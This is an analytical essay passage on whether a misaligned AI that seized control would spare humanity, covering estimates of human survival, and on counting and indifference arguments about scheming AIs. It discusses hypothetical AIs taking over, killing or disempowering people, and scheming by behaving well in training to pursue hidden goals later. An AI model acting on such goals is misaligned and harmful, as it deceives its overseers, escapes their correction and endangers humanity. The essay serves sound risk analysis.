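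Some researchers doubt that advanced AI systems would have a single consistent goal. Training might instead produce competing rules of thumb that apply in different situations, as much human behaviour seems to. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that highly capable systems will almost certainly be able to plan, because planning is a flexible way to solve problems, and a system that plans can notice that power would be useful. Some rules of thumb could also favour gaining power, if gaining power had led to success in training.

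This makes it plausible that an AI would recognise opportunities to gain power, but it could still turn them down. A system made of competing rules might also have a rule against harming people or taking more than it needs. Humans provide some evidence on both sides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, while Thorstad thinks most normal people would find the idea unappealing.

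One of the few things that could deter an AI with no concern for people is the harm it might suffer in a conflict. Companies and governments keep many agreements with partners they don't care about because breaking those agreements would damage their own interests. An AI that humans cannot stop has much less to fear from breaking an agreement, so any restraint would have to come mostly from its own goals or from some benefit it gets from leaving people alone.

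## Could an AI that does not share human values leave humanity room to live?

Suppose an AI has taken control and its goals are not human goals. It might kill people because it wants the matter and energy in their bodies and surroundings for something else, or because it sees them as a threat. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares calls humans "clever antagonists", who might, for example, build a second AI with different goals. People could also die because the AI's industry ruins their habitat, as in the waste-heat example.

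The threat humans pose to an AI shrinks as the AI grows stronger. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes a "Goldilocks zone" of ability in which an AI can overpower humans but still benefits from their labour or is still threatened by them. Humans pose little threat to an AI far above that zone, so this reason for killing them matters most during a takeover and soon after it. The other reason, that the AI could use the planet for something else, doesn't weaken, because a stronger AI can find more uses for it.

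### What sparing the Earth would cost

The Sun shines in all directions, and the Earth catches only the light that falls on its disc. With an Earth radius *R* of 6.4 million metres and a distance *d* from the Sun of 150 billion metres, the Earth's share of the Sun's output is

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R*/2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere, would lose that much of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. Keeping people alive takes far less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, less than a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, though growing their food takes a good deal more.

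Sparing humanity would mainly delay an AI that can reach other stars. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use.

Some people conclude that humans would be safe. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* argues that AI would prefer space because it does best in a cold vacuum, so it has no reason to compete for our planet. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answers such reasoning with an analogy. The billionaire Bernard Arnault has about $170 billion, and the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, applied to his wealth,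 comes to $77.18. He won't send you that money just because he can afford it. Even if he gave such sums away at random, he would run out after about two billion gifts, and there are far more than two billion things to spend $77 on.

The reply works against any argument that relies only on the size of the solar system. If the AI cares about people, it can keep them alive on a fraction of the Earth's sunlight, and if it doesn't, a bigger solar system gives it no reason to start. But the size still determines how much concern is enough. Suppose the AI values an outcome by the share of the Sun's energy it collects, plus a bonus *w* if people survive. It will leave the gap that lets sunlight reach the Earth whenever *w* is greater than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a bonus of one billionth would be enough, but with no bonus it would not leave the gap, however little energy it gave up by doing so.

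Offering to trade with an AI might not secure humans the sunlight they need, because the AI could gain more by using the resources that keep them alive. Two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trading hot dogs for buns cuts the richer country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the poorer country's from 50 to 45. But this assumes that both countries' workers go on existing whatever happens. If a person's work is worth 5 to an AI, and the land and energy that keep the person alive would be worth 50 in its factories, the AI loses 45 by keeping the person alive to trade with. Horses could still do some useful work after cars arrived, but it was often worth less than their hay.

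### How little kindness would be enough?

So the dispute is about whether an AI would have that billionth of concern. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued in an exchange with Soares that it might well. He defines kindness as caring, at least slightly, whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want, and he thinks humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on this. We kill cows because we get something out of it, but we wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. Christiano takes Yudkowsky and Soares to expect AIs with less than a trillionth of concern, which would make them at least a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species we have been able to observe.

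Humans are only one example, which is weak evidence, and we may be generalising from our own quirks. That objection would be fair if someone had predicted that AIs would like art because humans do. Christiano answers that the question about kindness doesn't come from a human quirk, because any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would spare it, and the one such species we know of turned out to be somewhat kind.

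Yudkowsky explains human kindness by a list of accidents in our history, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict what other people will do. He expects machine learning to repeat almost none of them. Christiano thinks the list supports the opposite conclusion. If ten separate factors each added a little kindness, other minds would probably have helpful accidents of their own, and humans are less likely to be an extreme case. He did find one argument against AIs being kind compelling, which is that evolution shaped humans while they were not yet very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. But he thinks this would remove kindness only if kindness were a handicap in training.

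Soares's main objection is that there are many ways to "satisfy the preferences" of weaker beings, and most of them might be terrible for us. If an AI granted people's wishes, only the most careful people might end up alive and well. An AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences might not let the baby grow up. Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understand friendship. An AI with a small budget for humans might likewise spend it on something similar that it likes better.

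Christiano replied that when ordinary people want to help someone, they notice if their help is unwelcome and try something else. He argued that respect for autonomy is enough to avoid killing everyone, even without a full theory of what is good for humans. Soares still worried that people could agree to every step and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. But the exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking there is at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI would keep people around and alter them instead of killing them.

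Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about survival. Wanting not to kill humans is much simpler than wanting to give them the future they would choose on reflection, and an AI could get the second badly wrong while managing the first. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, a 2024 forum thread, nevertheless describes the debate as unresolved.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to this question in the online supplement to their 2025 book. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they admit that humans care a tiny amount about many odd things, and that the idea of free people getting what they want does appear in an AI's training data. But they mostly doubt that AIs acquire preferences from whatever concepts appear in the data, and they describe caring about humans in the right way as a narrow target.

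*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page of the supplement, also rejects the hope that an AI would keep humans because it likes something they provide. The AI company xAI, for instance, has planned to make its AI care about truth and curiosity, on the theory that humans generate truths and inspire curiosity. The page argues that humans are almost never the most efficient way to provide what an AI likes. An AI that loved symmetry could have crystals, which are more symmetrical than people and need no food. *Losing the Future*, from the same supplement, gives the general principle that a feature of life will probably last only if some mind prefers it to every other option.

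That principle is too strong for an AI with many separate concerns. People keep old dogs that aren't the most efficient companions because they care about those particular dogs. The kindness Christiano describes is likewise directed at whoever already exists, so a more efficient or better substitute wouldn't satisfy it. Another participant in the exchange thought that this attachment would not survive long reflection, and that both humans and AIs would end up preferring better minds to the ones that already existed. Christiano doubted that humans would give up 99 per cent of their kindness in this way.

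### Does more always mean better?

The $77 argument depends on every bit of sunlight being worth taking. This is true for an AI whose value grows linearly with resources, so the last ten-billionth of the Sun's energy is worth as much to it as the first. But Carlsmith points out that linearity is an assumption. An AI might get 99 per cent of what it could ever want from very few resources, and need the galaxies only for the last 1 per cent. In the earlier calculation, if only that last 1 per cent depended on collecting sunlight, the AI would lose a hundred times less by leaving the gap, and a bonus of 5 × 10⁻¹² would be enough to save the Earth.

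An AI that values extra resources less as it gets more of them gives up less by sparing humans, but it still needs a reason to spare them. If it gains even slightly from more energy and cares nothing for people, it will still close the gap. If extra energy stops benefiting it altogether, it loses nothing by leaving the gap, but it has no reason to leave it. Humans might be able to get such an AI to cooperate early on by giving it what it wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends this but warns that it won't work indefinitely, because AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control.

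Yudkowsky expects a misaligned AI to have at least one open-ended desire. He argues that if training gives an AI a hundred odd preferences, more energy could probably always serve one of them a little better, which would give the AI enough reason to enclose the Sun. Carlsmith accepts that if part of an AI's values called for ever more resources, that part would come to dominate its use of them, but says it is a further hypothesis that the AI has such a part. Christiano draws hope from the same messy values, since one of them might be a slight kindness toward humans. If each of a hundred preferences had an independent 1 per cent chance of being such a kindness, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one. If each had a one in a million chance, the total would be only 0.01 per cent. Messy values therefore make both an open-ended desire and some kindness more likely, but nobody has measured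 by how much.

An impatient AI can lose far more by sparing people. If it values any result 5 per cent less for each year it has to wait, it loses about 0.4 per cent of everything it hopes to achieve when it is delayed by a month. That is nearly ten million times what it would lose by giving up the sunlight. Greenblatt notes that such an AI would also gain less from a slow takeover and might prefer to make a deal with humans.

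### What the estimates say

Greenblatt thinks it about 85 per cent likely that an AI that has taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20 per cent likely that a small motive would fail for some reason. That leaves a chance of roughly 70 per cent that the motive exists and is enough. It could fail through neglect, for example. Human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny goals unrelated to their main work, and an AI might similarly never act on the motive.

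A small motive to spare humans would also do little to prevent deaths from other causes. Greenblatt gives a 15 per cent chance that industrial expansion causes extinction, 4 per cent that the AI wants people dead or changed beyond recognition, and 5 per cent that the takeover itself causes extinction, if expansion hasn't already. A weaker AI might have to kill more people to be sure of winning. Altogether, he expects about half of all people to die, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. Christiano similarly gives a chance of about 50 per cent that a takeover kills billions. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, say that everyone dying is "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival.

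Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, and his 85 per cent estimate depends partly on some exotic possibilities. Aliens might offer the AI something in return for keeping humans alive. Or the AI might expect a reward from civilisations it can't communicate with, if each side can predict what the other would do (acausal trade). Human civilisations elsewhere could be among those offering rewards, but only if some of them had kept control of their own AI and so had something to offer.

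One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that an AI would have even a little concern for people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and the chance of such concern coming from training at only about 1 per cent. The reader argues that whether an AI cares about people affects whether it takes over. If developers had managed to make an AI care about people for their own sake, it probably wouldn't have taken over. If it did take over, whatever it learned about humans is more likely to be a distortion, such as a wish for simulated people who constantly praise it. This seems right as far as it goes, and it means we can't assume that an AI that has seized power would be as kind as today's systems. But an AI can want power for other reasons and still be reluctant to kill people, as many human conquerors have been.

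### If there are several AIs

If several AIs are in control, human survival depends more on whether they can make and keep agreements than on how many of them care about humans. Suppose ten AIs share the Sun's output equally, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of caring enough about humans to give up some energy for their survival. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would take about 4.5 billionths of one AI's share. If a caring AI can get the others to spare the Earth by giving them that much energy, humans survive whenever at least one of the ten cares, which is 65 per cent of the time. But if any AI that doesn't care can use up the Earth without the others' agreement, humans survive only if all ten care, and the chance of that is one in ten billion.

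Competition can also increase what an AI gives up by sparing humans. If AIs are racing to expand and can't coordinate, one that slows down for the sake of humans may lose a large part of its resources to the others. Greenblatt counts this among the main ways a small motive to spare humans could fail. Even if most of the AIs were content with little, a few that wanted rapid growth could still bring it about unless the others stopped them. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if a company's AI escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

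Bales is more hopeful about a world with several competing AIs. Humans could ally with some of them against others, and an AI that risked retaliation might find trade safer than force. He adds that trade does not always prevent conflict, since a country with many trading partners loses less by fighting one of them. These protections would matter much more before a takeover than after one.

### Alive but not in control

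The reader who doubted Greenblatt's estimate gives an example of how an AI could care about people and still give them almost nothing. In the example, the AI counts each human death as a loss of 1, a star in its own hands as a gain of 1,000 and a star in human hands as a gain of 10. It would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people. But it would never give people a star they didn't need to survive, because doing so would lower its total by 990.

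Bales distinguishes three ways in which AIs could disempower people who are still alive. In *domination*, AIs have illegitimate power over what people do. In *incapacitation*, people lose the ability to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. These need not occur together. In one of his scenarios, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. These humans are disenfranchised but need not be incapacitated. Disenfranchisement also doesn't necessarily require AIs to seize power. A paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, which *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* discusses, argues that humans could lose their influence step by step as machines replace them in the economy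 and in decision-making.

Bales's scenario counts as a success under the narrow version of the argument, because humans survive. Whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on how the value of a human future grows with resources, as in the case of a happy civilisation confined to one galaxy. If the galaxy's hundred billion or so stars all shone like the Sun, the sunlight that reaches the Earth would be less than five parts in a thousand billion billion of their output. But someone who believes that a few billion good lives on one planet achieve most of what matters may think humanity has lost rather little.

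Whether the outcome would be an existential catastrophe also depends on whose potential counts. Bostrom's definition, which Bales quotes, refers to the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include the AIs. If their civilisation were a good one, the loss might be small even though humans had no part in it. But in *Losing the Future*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would have significantly less than a 50 per cent chance of caring about consciousness at all, and a lower chance of caring about happy experiences.

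Bales doesn't settle whether his scenario is bad. He suggests the answer may differ before and after the AIs exist. Once they do, it might be fair for them to have most of the influence, if they have moral status and greatly outnumber us, but that is no reason to create them. People would also keep the Earth only as long as the AI wanted them to have it. If it cared about them only enough to give up a billionth of its resources, it could take the Earth back for any new use it valued slightly more.

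## What probability distribution over outcomes does the argument assume?

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI would spare humanity mainly because they disagree about which goals AIs are likely to have. The argument from the size of the space of world states also needs a premise about how likely different outcomes are, although it seems to require only that few states be acceptable, and so to avoid this dispute. Without that premise, as the first section explained, a small share of acceptable states does not imply a small probability of reaching one. People who make the argument seldom state the premise or name the measure behind the share, though Critch and Krueger concede that the answer depends on the distribution from which the AI comes.

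The choice of scale made little difference in the first section's temperature example, but it matters much more over a wider range. Suppose that humans need the Earth's surface to stay between 273 and 323 kelvin (about 0 to 50 °C), and that the possible temperatures run from 1 to 1,000,000 kelvin. The acceptable band is 0.005 per cent of the range on a linear scale, but about 1.2 per cent on a logarithmic scale, more than 200 times as much. On a scale of reciprocal temperature, which physicists also use, it is about 0.06 per cent. Raising the upper limit from 10,000 to 1,000,000 kelvin makes the band's share of the range a hundred times smaller on the linear scale, but only a third smaller on the logarithmic scale.

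Human bodies are the same in all these calculations. An AI that heated the planet would do it through some physical process, such as running machines, which would make some temperatures more likely than others whichever scale we used.

### The principle of indifference

People often supply the missing distribution by applying the principle of indifference without saying so. In *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, Novack states that if you have no more reason to believe A than B, or B than A, you shouldn't believe either more than the other. For a six-sided die, this gives each face a probability of 1/6. The principle becomes hard to apply when we can divide up the possibilities in more than one way.

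Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* gives the example of a reporter who asked a man in Australia about his chance of winning a new lottery. The man answered, "Fifty-fifty, either I win or I don't." He had treated winning and losing as equally likely, when he should have treated each of the millions of combinations of lottery balls as equally likely. We know this because the organisers use a machine designed to give every combination the same chance.

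Often there is no such machine. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, explains the difficulty using a paradox named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and a chord of the circle drawn at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- Choose two random points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
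- Choose a radius and a random point along it, then draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
- Choose a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint lies within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

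All three calculations are correct, but they describe different ways of drawing a chord. Spinning a pointer twice to choose the ends gives a long chord a third of the time, while scattering darts evenly over the disc to choose the midpoint gives one a quarter of the time. The post concludes that "random" has no meaning until we know how the choice is made, and that this also applies to a "random" AI. It compares counting goals to using a Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. A goal is only one feature of a mind, so a set of minds that looks small when we sort minds by goal may not be small when we sort them another way.

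Philosophers still disagree about the principle. Novack reports that many consider it demonstrably false because of examples of this kind. Roger White defends it by arguing that in these examples we have more reason to believe one possibility than another, so the principle doesn't apply to them. Novack also accepts the principle but thinks White's defence relies on false premises. Even if the principle is true, it applies only when our reasons are evenly balanced. We know a good deal about how developers make AI systems, so our reasons are unlikely to be evenly balanced between all the goals an AI could have.

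### Two to the trillionth power

Yudkowsky also estimated, in 2008, that there are roughly two to the trillionth power possible minds whose makeup could be specified in a trillion bits or less. He wrote that any claim about all of these minds has that many chances to be false, while any claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true.

This is a good reason to be wary of claims that every AI, or no AI, will do something. It supports the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible, but it doesn't show what most minds are like. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* makes the same argument with two to the billionth power, and a LessWrong page on orthogonality uses two to the millionth. Both reach the same conclusion because it doesn't depend on the size of the exponent.

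A larger space doesn't have to contain a smaller share of acceptable minds either. Suppose a mind is kind to humans exactly when 100 particular bits of its description have the right values. Kind minds then make up one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the total, whether a description has a million bits or a trillion, because adding bits multiplies the numbers of kind and unkind minds by the same factor.

Yudkowsky goes further in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, predicting that real aliens won't look like the ones on television, which tend to have two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand. Human bodies are a tiny part of the space of possible bodies, and the prediction is only that aliens will fall outside that part, so it is less bold than it may sound. He calls this an "antiprediction" and makes a similar one about minds, that aliens won't have a sense of humour.

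He also applies the idea to how quickly an AI might improve itself once explosive self-improvement begins. The range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ computing steps is fairly narrow on a logarithmic scale, so he expects the process to take either fewer steps than that or more. On a computer of that time, this means less than a week or more than a century. He admits that this is a naive version of the argument. On a linear scale, the same range contains 99.99 per cent of the numbers up to 10¹⁹, so we would expect the number of steps to fall inside it.

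The antiprediction about aliens is reasonable because real aliens would have evolved without any connection to us. Aliens on television look human because humans invent them and usually cast human actors to play them. Humans also make AI systems, and train them largely on human writing, so in this respect an AI has more in common with a television alien than with a real one.

### If counting worked, networks would overfit

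In 2024, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published a detailed critique of counting arguments. They focused on one from Carlsmith's report on *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can later pursue goals of its own. The argument is that an AI that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high rewards, while a schemer could have almost any goal, because almost any goal might give it a reason to behave well for now. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the possible AIs that earn high rewards, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

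Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. A neural network *overfits* when it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, for instance because it has memorised the answers. There are far more ways to overfit than to do well on new examples, because doing well requires following a fairly specific rule, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on new examples. The parody concludes that we should expect training to produce networks that overfit. In practice, trained networks usually do quite well on new examples.

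One of Belrose and Pope's examples is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on only 992 problems. A function that gets those 992 right can still give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the others. The share of these functions that get more than half of the remaining problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to calculate, but logarithms put it at roughly one in 10 to the power of 185 million. The network still learned one of these rare functions, since it could add numbers it had never seen.

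The first section gave the limit *P* ≤ *k* × *s*, where *P* is the probability of an acceptable outcome, *s* is the share of possibilities that are acceptable, and *k* is the largest factor by which any set's probability can exceed its share. For the network that learned addition, *s* is one in 10 to the power of 185 million and *P* is not small, so *k* has to be around 10 to the power of 185 million or more. A defender of the argument about world states therefore can't just assume that *k* is small.

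Belrose and Pope think both counting arguments wrongly apply the principle of indifference where nothing justifies it. The principle works for dice because people design them to land on each face equally often. People could also make dice that favour one face, and nobody could detect this by counting the faces. The count of permutations in Turner and colleagues' theorem about power needs a similar justification before anyone can use it to predict anything about trained systems.

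The philosopher Michael Huemer has tried to defend the principle of indifference by restricting it to quantities that explain the others. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If every length is equally likely, the chance of a side shorter than 1 centimetre is 1/2. If every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8. Under Huemer's rule, we should apply the principle to length if the factory's machine sets the length and the volume follows from it.

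Huemer's rule might justify counting goals if an AI had a separate "goal slot" whose contents explained its behaviour. We could then be indifferent between goals without being indifferent between behaviours, and the parody would no longer apply. Belrose and Pope reject the rule, but they also argue that it wouldn't help, because an AI's goals are only a way of describing patterns in its behaviour. Carlsmith disagrees. He argues that if he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there, his goal is surely part of the explanation.

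Carlsmith seems right about that, but counting goals still has a problem. An AI's training data, rewards and network design help explain its goals, so Huemer's rule would have us start with those. Training shapes an AI's goals, the goals shape its actions, and the actions help determine the state of the world, so world states are an even worse place to start.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. We can't use that figure as the chance of catastrophe, because an AI can be misaligned without deceiving anyone, and people might deliberately give it dangerous goals. But their objection also applies to the argument from world states. Both arguments go from "most possibilities are bad" to "the actual one is probably bad" without showing that the process that picks the actual one is equally likely to pick any of them.

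The parody has limits too. It shows that counting can give a wrong answer, not that it always does. Developers can also test a network on new sums and discard it if it fails, but they couldn't discard an AI that nobody can stop. The acceptable region is narrow because of the physical needs of the human body, which don't depend on how anyone trains an AI.

### Bob goes to a restaurant

Carlsmith prefers what he calls the "hazy" version of the argument to the strict count. In the hazy version, there seem to be lots of ways for an AI to end up as a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we can explain why training avoids them. He admits that this is "not especially principled".

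In reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith imagines a man who went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all we know, it seems reasonable to assign a high probability to his having chosen a Chinese restaurant, and strange to be confident that he didn't. The probability is 91 per cent if we treat each restaurant as equally likely, and 33 per cent if we treat each cuisine as equally likely. Carlsmith doesn't commit to a figure.

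Suppose we learn that Bob went golfing the week before, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess that he went to the cinema, but Carlsmith doesn't see why that mistake should greatly change our view of where Bob had dinner. Similarly, he says, the fact that networks don't overfit is evidence against scheming only if training avoids both for the same reason. He would welcome evidence of such a reason and thinks it could quickly outweigh anything we learn from counting.

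He also asks what we should believe if one of a town's 1,000 inhabitants is a murderer and we know nothing else. Indifference would give each of them a probability of about one in a thousand. Belrose answered that this can work tolerably well because a detective cares about individual people, which makes them a natural unit to count. Goals have no such natural unit. Even in the murder case, a detective would do better to use whatever is known about each person.

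The example of Bob is persuasive partly because restaurants open where they can find customers. A city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants probably has many people who like Chinese food, and Bob may well be one of them. The number of possible goals that lead to scheming isn't similar evidence about which goals training will select. Still, Carlsmith is right that someone who knows nothing about how training selects goals shouldn't be confident that it will select good ones. That is enough to make the danger worth investigating, but not enough to support step 4 of the argument, that the outcome is *probably* bad.

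### Proteins and minds

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the case for AI catastrophe to the common creationist argument that evolution can't have produced some protein because only a tiny fraction of the possible chains of amino acids would work, perhaps one in 10⁷⁷. The creationist calculates the chance of getting the whole protein in a single draw. But evolution keeps small improvements and builds on them, and things that work tend to resemble other things that work. The proteins that let us see red and green, for example, are about 96 per cent similar, so getting one from the other is fairly easy, even though getting either from scratch would be extremely improbable.

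Developers start from human data and existing systems rather than drawing minds at random, and they usually change those systems in small steps, so they can study each one before making the next. Gyges points out that an untrained network, the nearest thing to a random draw, produces nothing useful. Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", and Gyges thinks only someone comparing the sizes of two spaces would put it that way.

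The comparison with proteins works well against anyone who infers that a good outcome is unlikely just because few possible minds are good, but it works less well as reassurance. Natural selection finds working proteins because they help organisms reproduce. It reliably produces capable animals, but it has no tendency to produce animals that are kind to other species. Training similarly favours whatever earns high rewards, so the comparison gives us a reason to expect capable AI systems, but a reason to expect good goals only if the rewards favour them.

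We also know that working proteins exist, so the creationist must have made a mistake somewhere, but nobody has yet seen what happens after people build an AI they cannot stop. Gyges's case relies on taking small steps and learning from each, whereas people couldn't undo the deployment of such an AI. Gyges accepts that incautious developers could cause a catastrophe but disputes the claim that catastrophe is close to certain. Yudkowsky and Soares have other arguments for that claim, including the one about optimisation, and this objection doesn't affect them.

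### Does almost every measure give the same answer?

A reader of *Counting arguments in AI safety* replied that we don't need to know the right measure, because almost any measure will make friendly goals a very small part of the space unless someone builds a lot of specific information into the measure. In the reader's example, some of the possible settings of an immense neural network's internal numbers would produce a superintelligence, but only a vanishingly small fraction of those superintelligences would be friendly.

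The temperature example offers some support. For one condition, the acceptable shares on the two main scales differed by a factor of more than 200. If survival depends on ten separate conditions, each with an acceptable band as narrow as the one for temperature, the acceptable share is about one in 10⁴³ on ordinary scales and about one in 10¹⁹ on logarithmic scales. These shares differ by a factor of nearly 10²⁴, but both are negligible.

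The post's author called the reply "a counting argument about counting arguments". To say that *most* measures make the region small, we need a way of measuring sets of measures, which brings back the original problem. The author then made a similar argument about animals. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small fraction would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain tissue. This might suggest that an animal smarter than a mouse is very unlikely to have legs, but it isn't that hard to create a selection process that tends to produce them. The author says nobody really knows how hard it is to create one that tends to produce AIs that don't kill us.

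The reader is right about measures that take no account of human values, and this matters for step 3 of the argument. If nothing aims an AI at the acceptable region, we shouldn't expect it to get there by luck. But developers put specific information about people into an AI when they train it, so training falls under the exception the reader allowed. The defence shows that a good outcome needs an explanation, but it doesn't rule out training as that explanation.

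Legs also help show when selection could fail. Selection favours legs for as long as an animal lives on land, because they help it find food and escape danger. Similarly, sparing humans helps an AI for as long as humans can retrain it or switch it off. Once they can't, selection no longer favours sparing them, and the AI will do so only if it has already acquired a lasting reason to.

### Counting programs, and favouring simple ones

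Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected that Belrose and Pope's parody wrongly counts functions, meaning complete lists of which answer goes with each question. Training produces something more like a program, and many different programs can carry out the same function.

Suppose that a program is a file of 1,000 bits. A rule for addition that takes up 100 bits leaves 900 that can contain anything, while a table of memorised answers that takes up 600 bits leaves only 400. There are 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many files with the rule as with the table, so counting files leads us to expect that a random file that fits the examples will contain the rule and get new sums right. Counting can therefore be a good guide, but the answer can reverse when we count something other than files.

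This leads to a *simplicity-weighted prior*. A prior is the probability we give something before looking at the evidence, and this one gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. That is the probability of getting that exact program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The prior therefore comes from treating 0 and 1 as equally likely at every bit, and it strongly favours short programs.

Gyges uses this to argue that the size of mind space is no cause for alarm, because nearly all the probability is on the simple possibilities, however many complicated ones there are. But simple goals aren't necessarily good for people. The goal of calculating the digits of pi takes far fewer words to describe than everything humans value. If describing human values took even 20 bits more, the prior would make the pi goal about a million times more probable.

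The length of a description also depends on the language. Anything written in one programming language can be run in another by adding a translator, so the two lengths differ by at most the length of the translator. But even a 100-bit translator can change the odds between two goals by a factor of up to about 10³⁰. *Counting arguments in AI safety* expresses doubt that there is one correct way to encode an AI's values, though some ways look stranger than others.

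An AI that has learned from human writing might have something like a short word for "what people want", which would make caring about that a simple goal for it. But it might also have one for "what people reward", which is a different goal. Simplicity doesn't determine which of the two goals training would produce, and Belrose doubts that a prior over computer programs is any guide to neural networks.

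### One number or a range?

If no single distribution is correct, perhaps we shouldn't give a single probability. *Counting arguments in AI safety* leans towards this view and mentions *Knightian uncertainty*, which is uncertainty we can't express as a definite probability. A reader objected that our bets reveal a probability anyway. For example, you would surely accept a bet in which you win a billion dollars if superintelligent AI spares humanity and lose one cent if it kills everyone (in some other world, so that you live to collect).

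Most people would probably accept this bet. But if you care only about the expected money, accepting it just shows that you think the chance of survival is above one in 100 billion. You could accept it and still refuse both sides of a bet at even odds. The author describes a similar attitude, with little willingness to bet near 50/50 and more at odds further from it. We can represent this attitude by a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

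Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting two numbers, *belief* and *plausibility*. In his example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Belief measures the evidence for an outcome. You know at least one side has a star, so your belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against the outcome. You know two sides are blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

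A single probability may not show how much of it comes from ignorance. Lohn describes two experts who both put the chance of a catastrophe at 25 per cent. One has 25 per cent belief that it will happen and 75 per cent belief that it won't. The other has 0.1 per cent belief that it will happen, 0.3 per cent belief that it won't, and no evidence about the remaining 99.6 per cent. For the second expert, the plausibility of a catastrophe, which adds that remainder to the belief that it will happen, is 99.7 per cent.

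Counting world states is a bit like estimating what is on a die's hidden sides from a list of every symbol that could have been carved there. Few of the symbols are stars, but the list isn't evidence of what the maker carved. By this standard, counting alone should leave the plausibility of catastrophe high and add very little to our belief in it. The resulting range, from nearly 0 to nearly 100 per cent, doesn't much help people decide whether to build the AI. To narrow it, they need evidence about particular AI systems.

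### How much evidence would outweigh a small prior?

Suppose that counting did justify prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000 that an AI's goals are acceptable, before we learn anything about how developers trained it. Each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the goals are acceptable than if they aren't. Evidence that doubles the odds provides one bit. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, about 20 bits would make the odds even, and another seven would raise the probability to 99 per cent.

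Overcoming much smaller priors takes surprisingly little more information. Making odds of one to 10¹⁰⁰ even takes about 332 bits. The reader who defended counting suggested odds of one to 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ for a random superintelligent network, while admitting that this was just the first number that came to mind. Making those odds even would take about 33,000 bits, or four kilobytes, the size of a few pages of plain text. The same reader guessed that training on human data might raise the chance of a friendly AI to around 20 per cent, and later training might raise it to perhaps 50 per cent, and said that almost all the work lies in finding out how training changes the odds.

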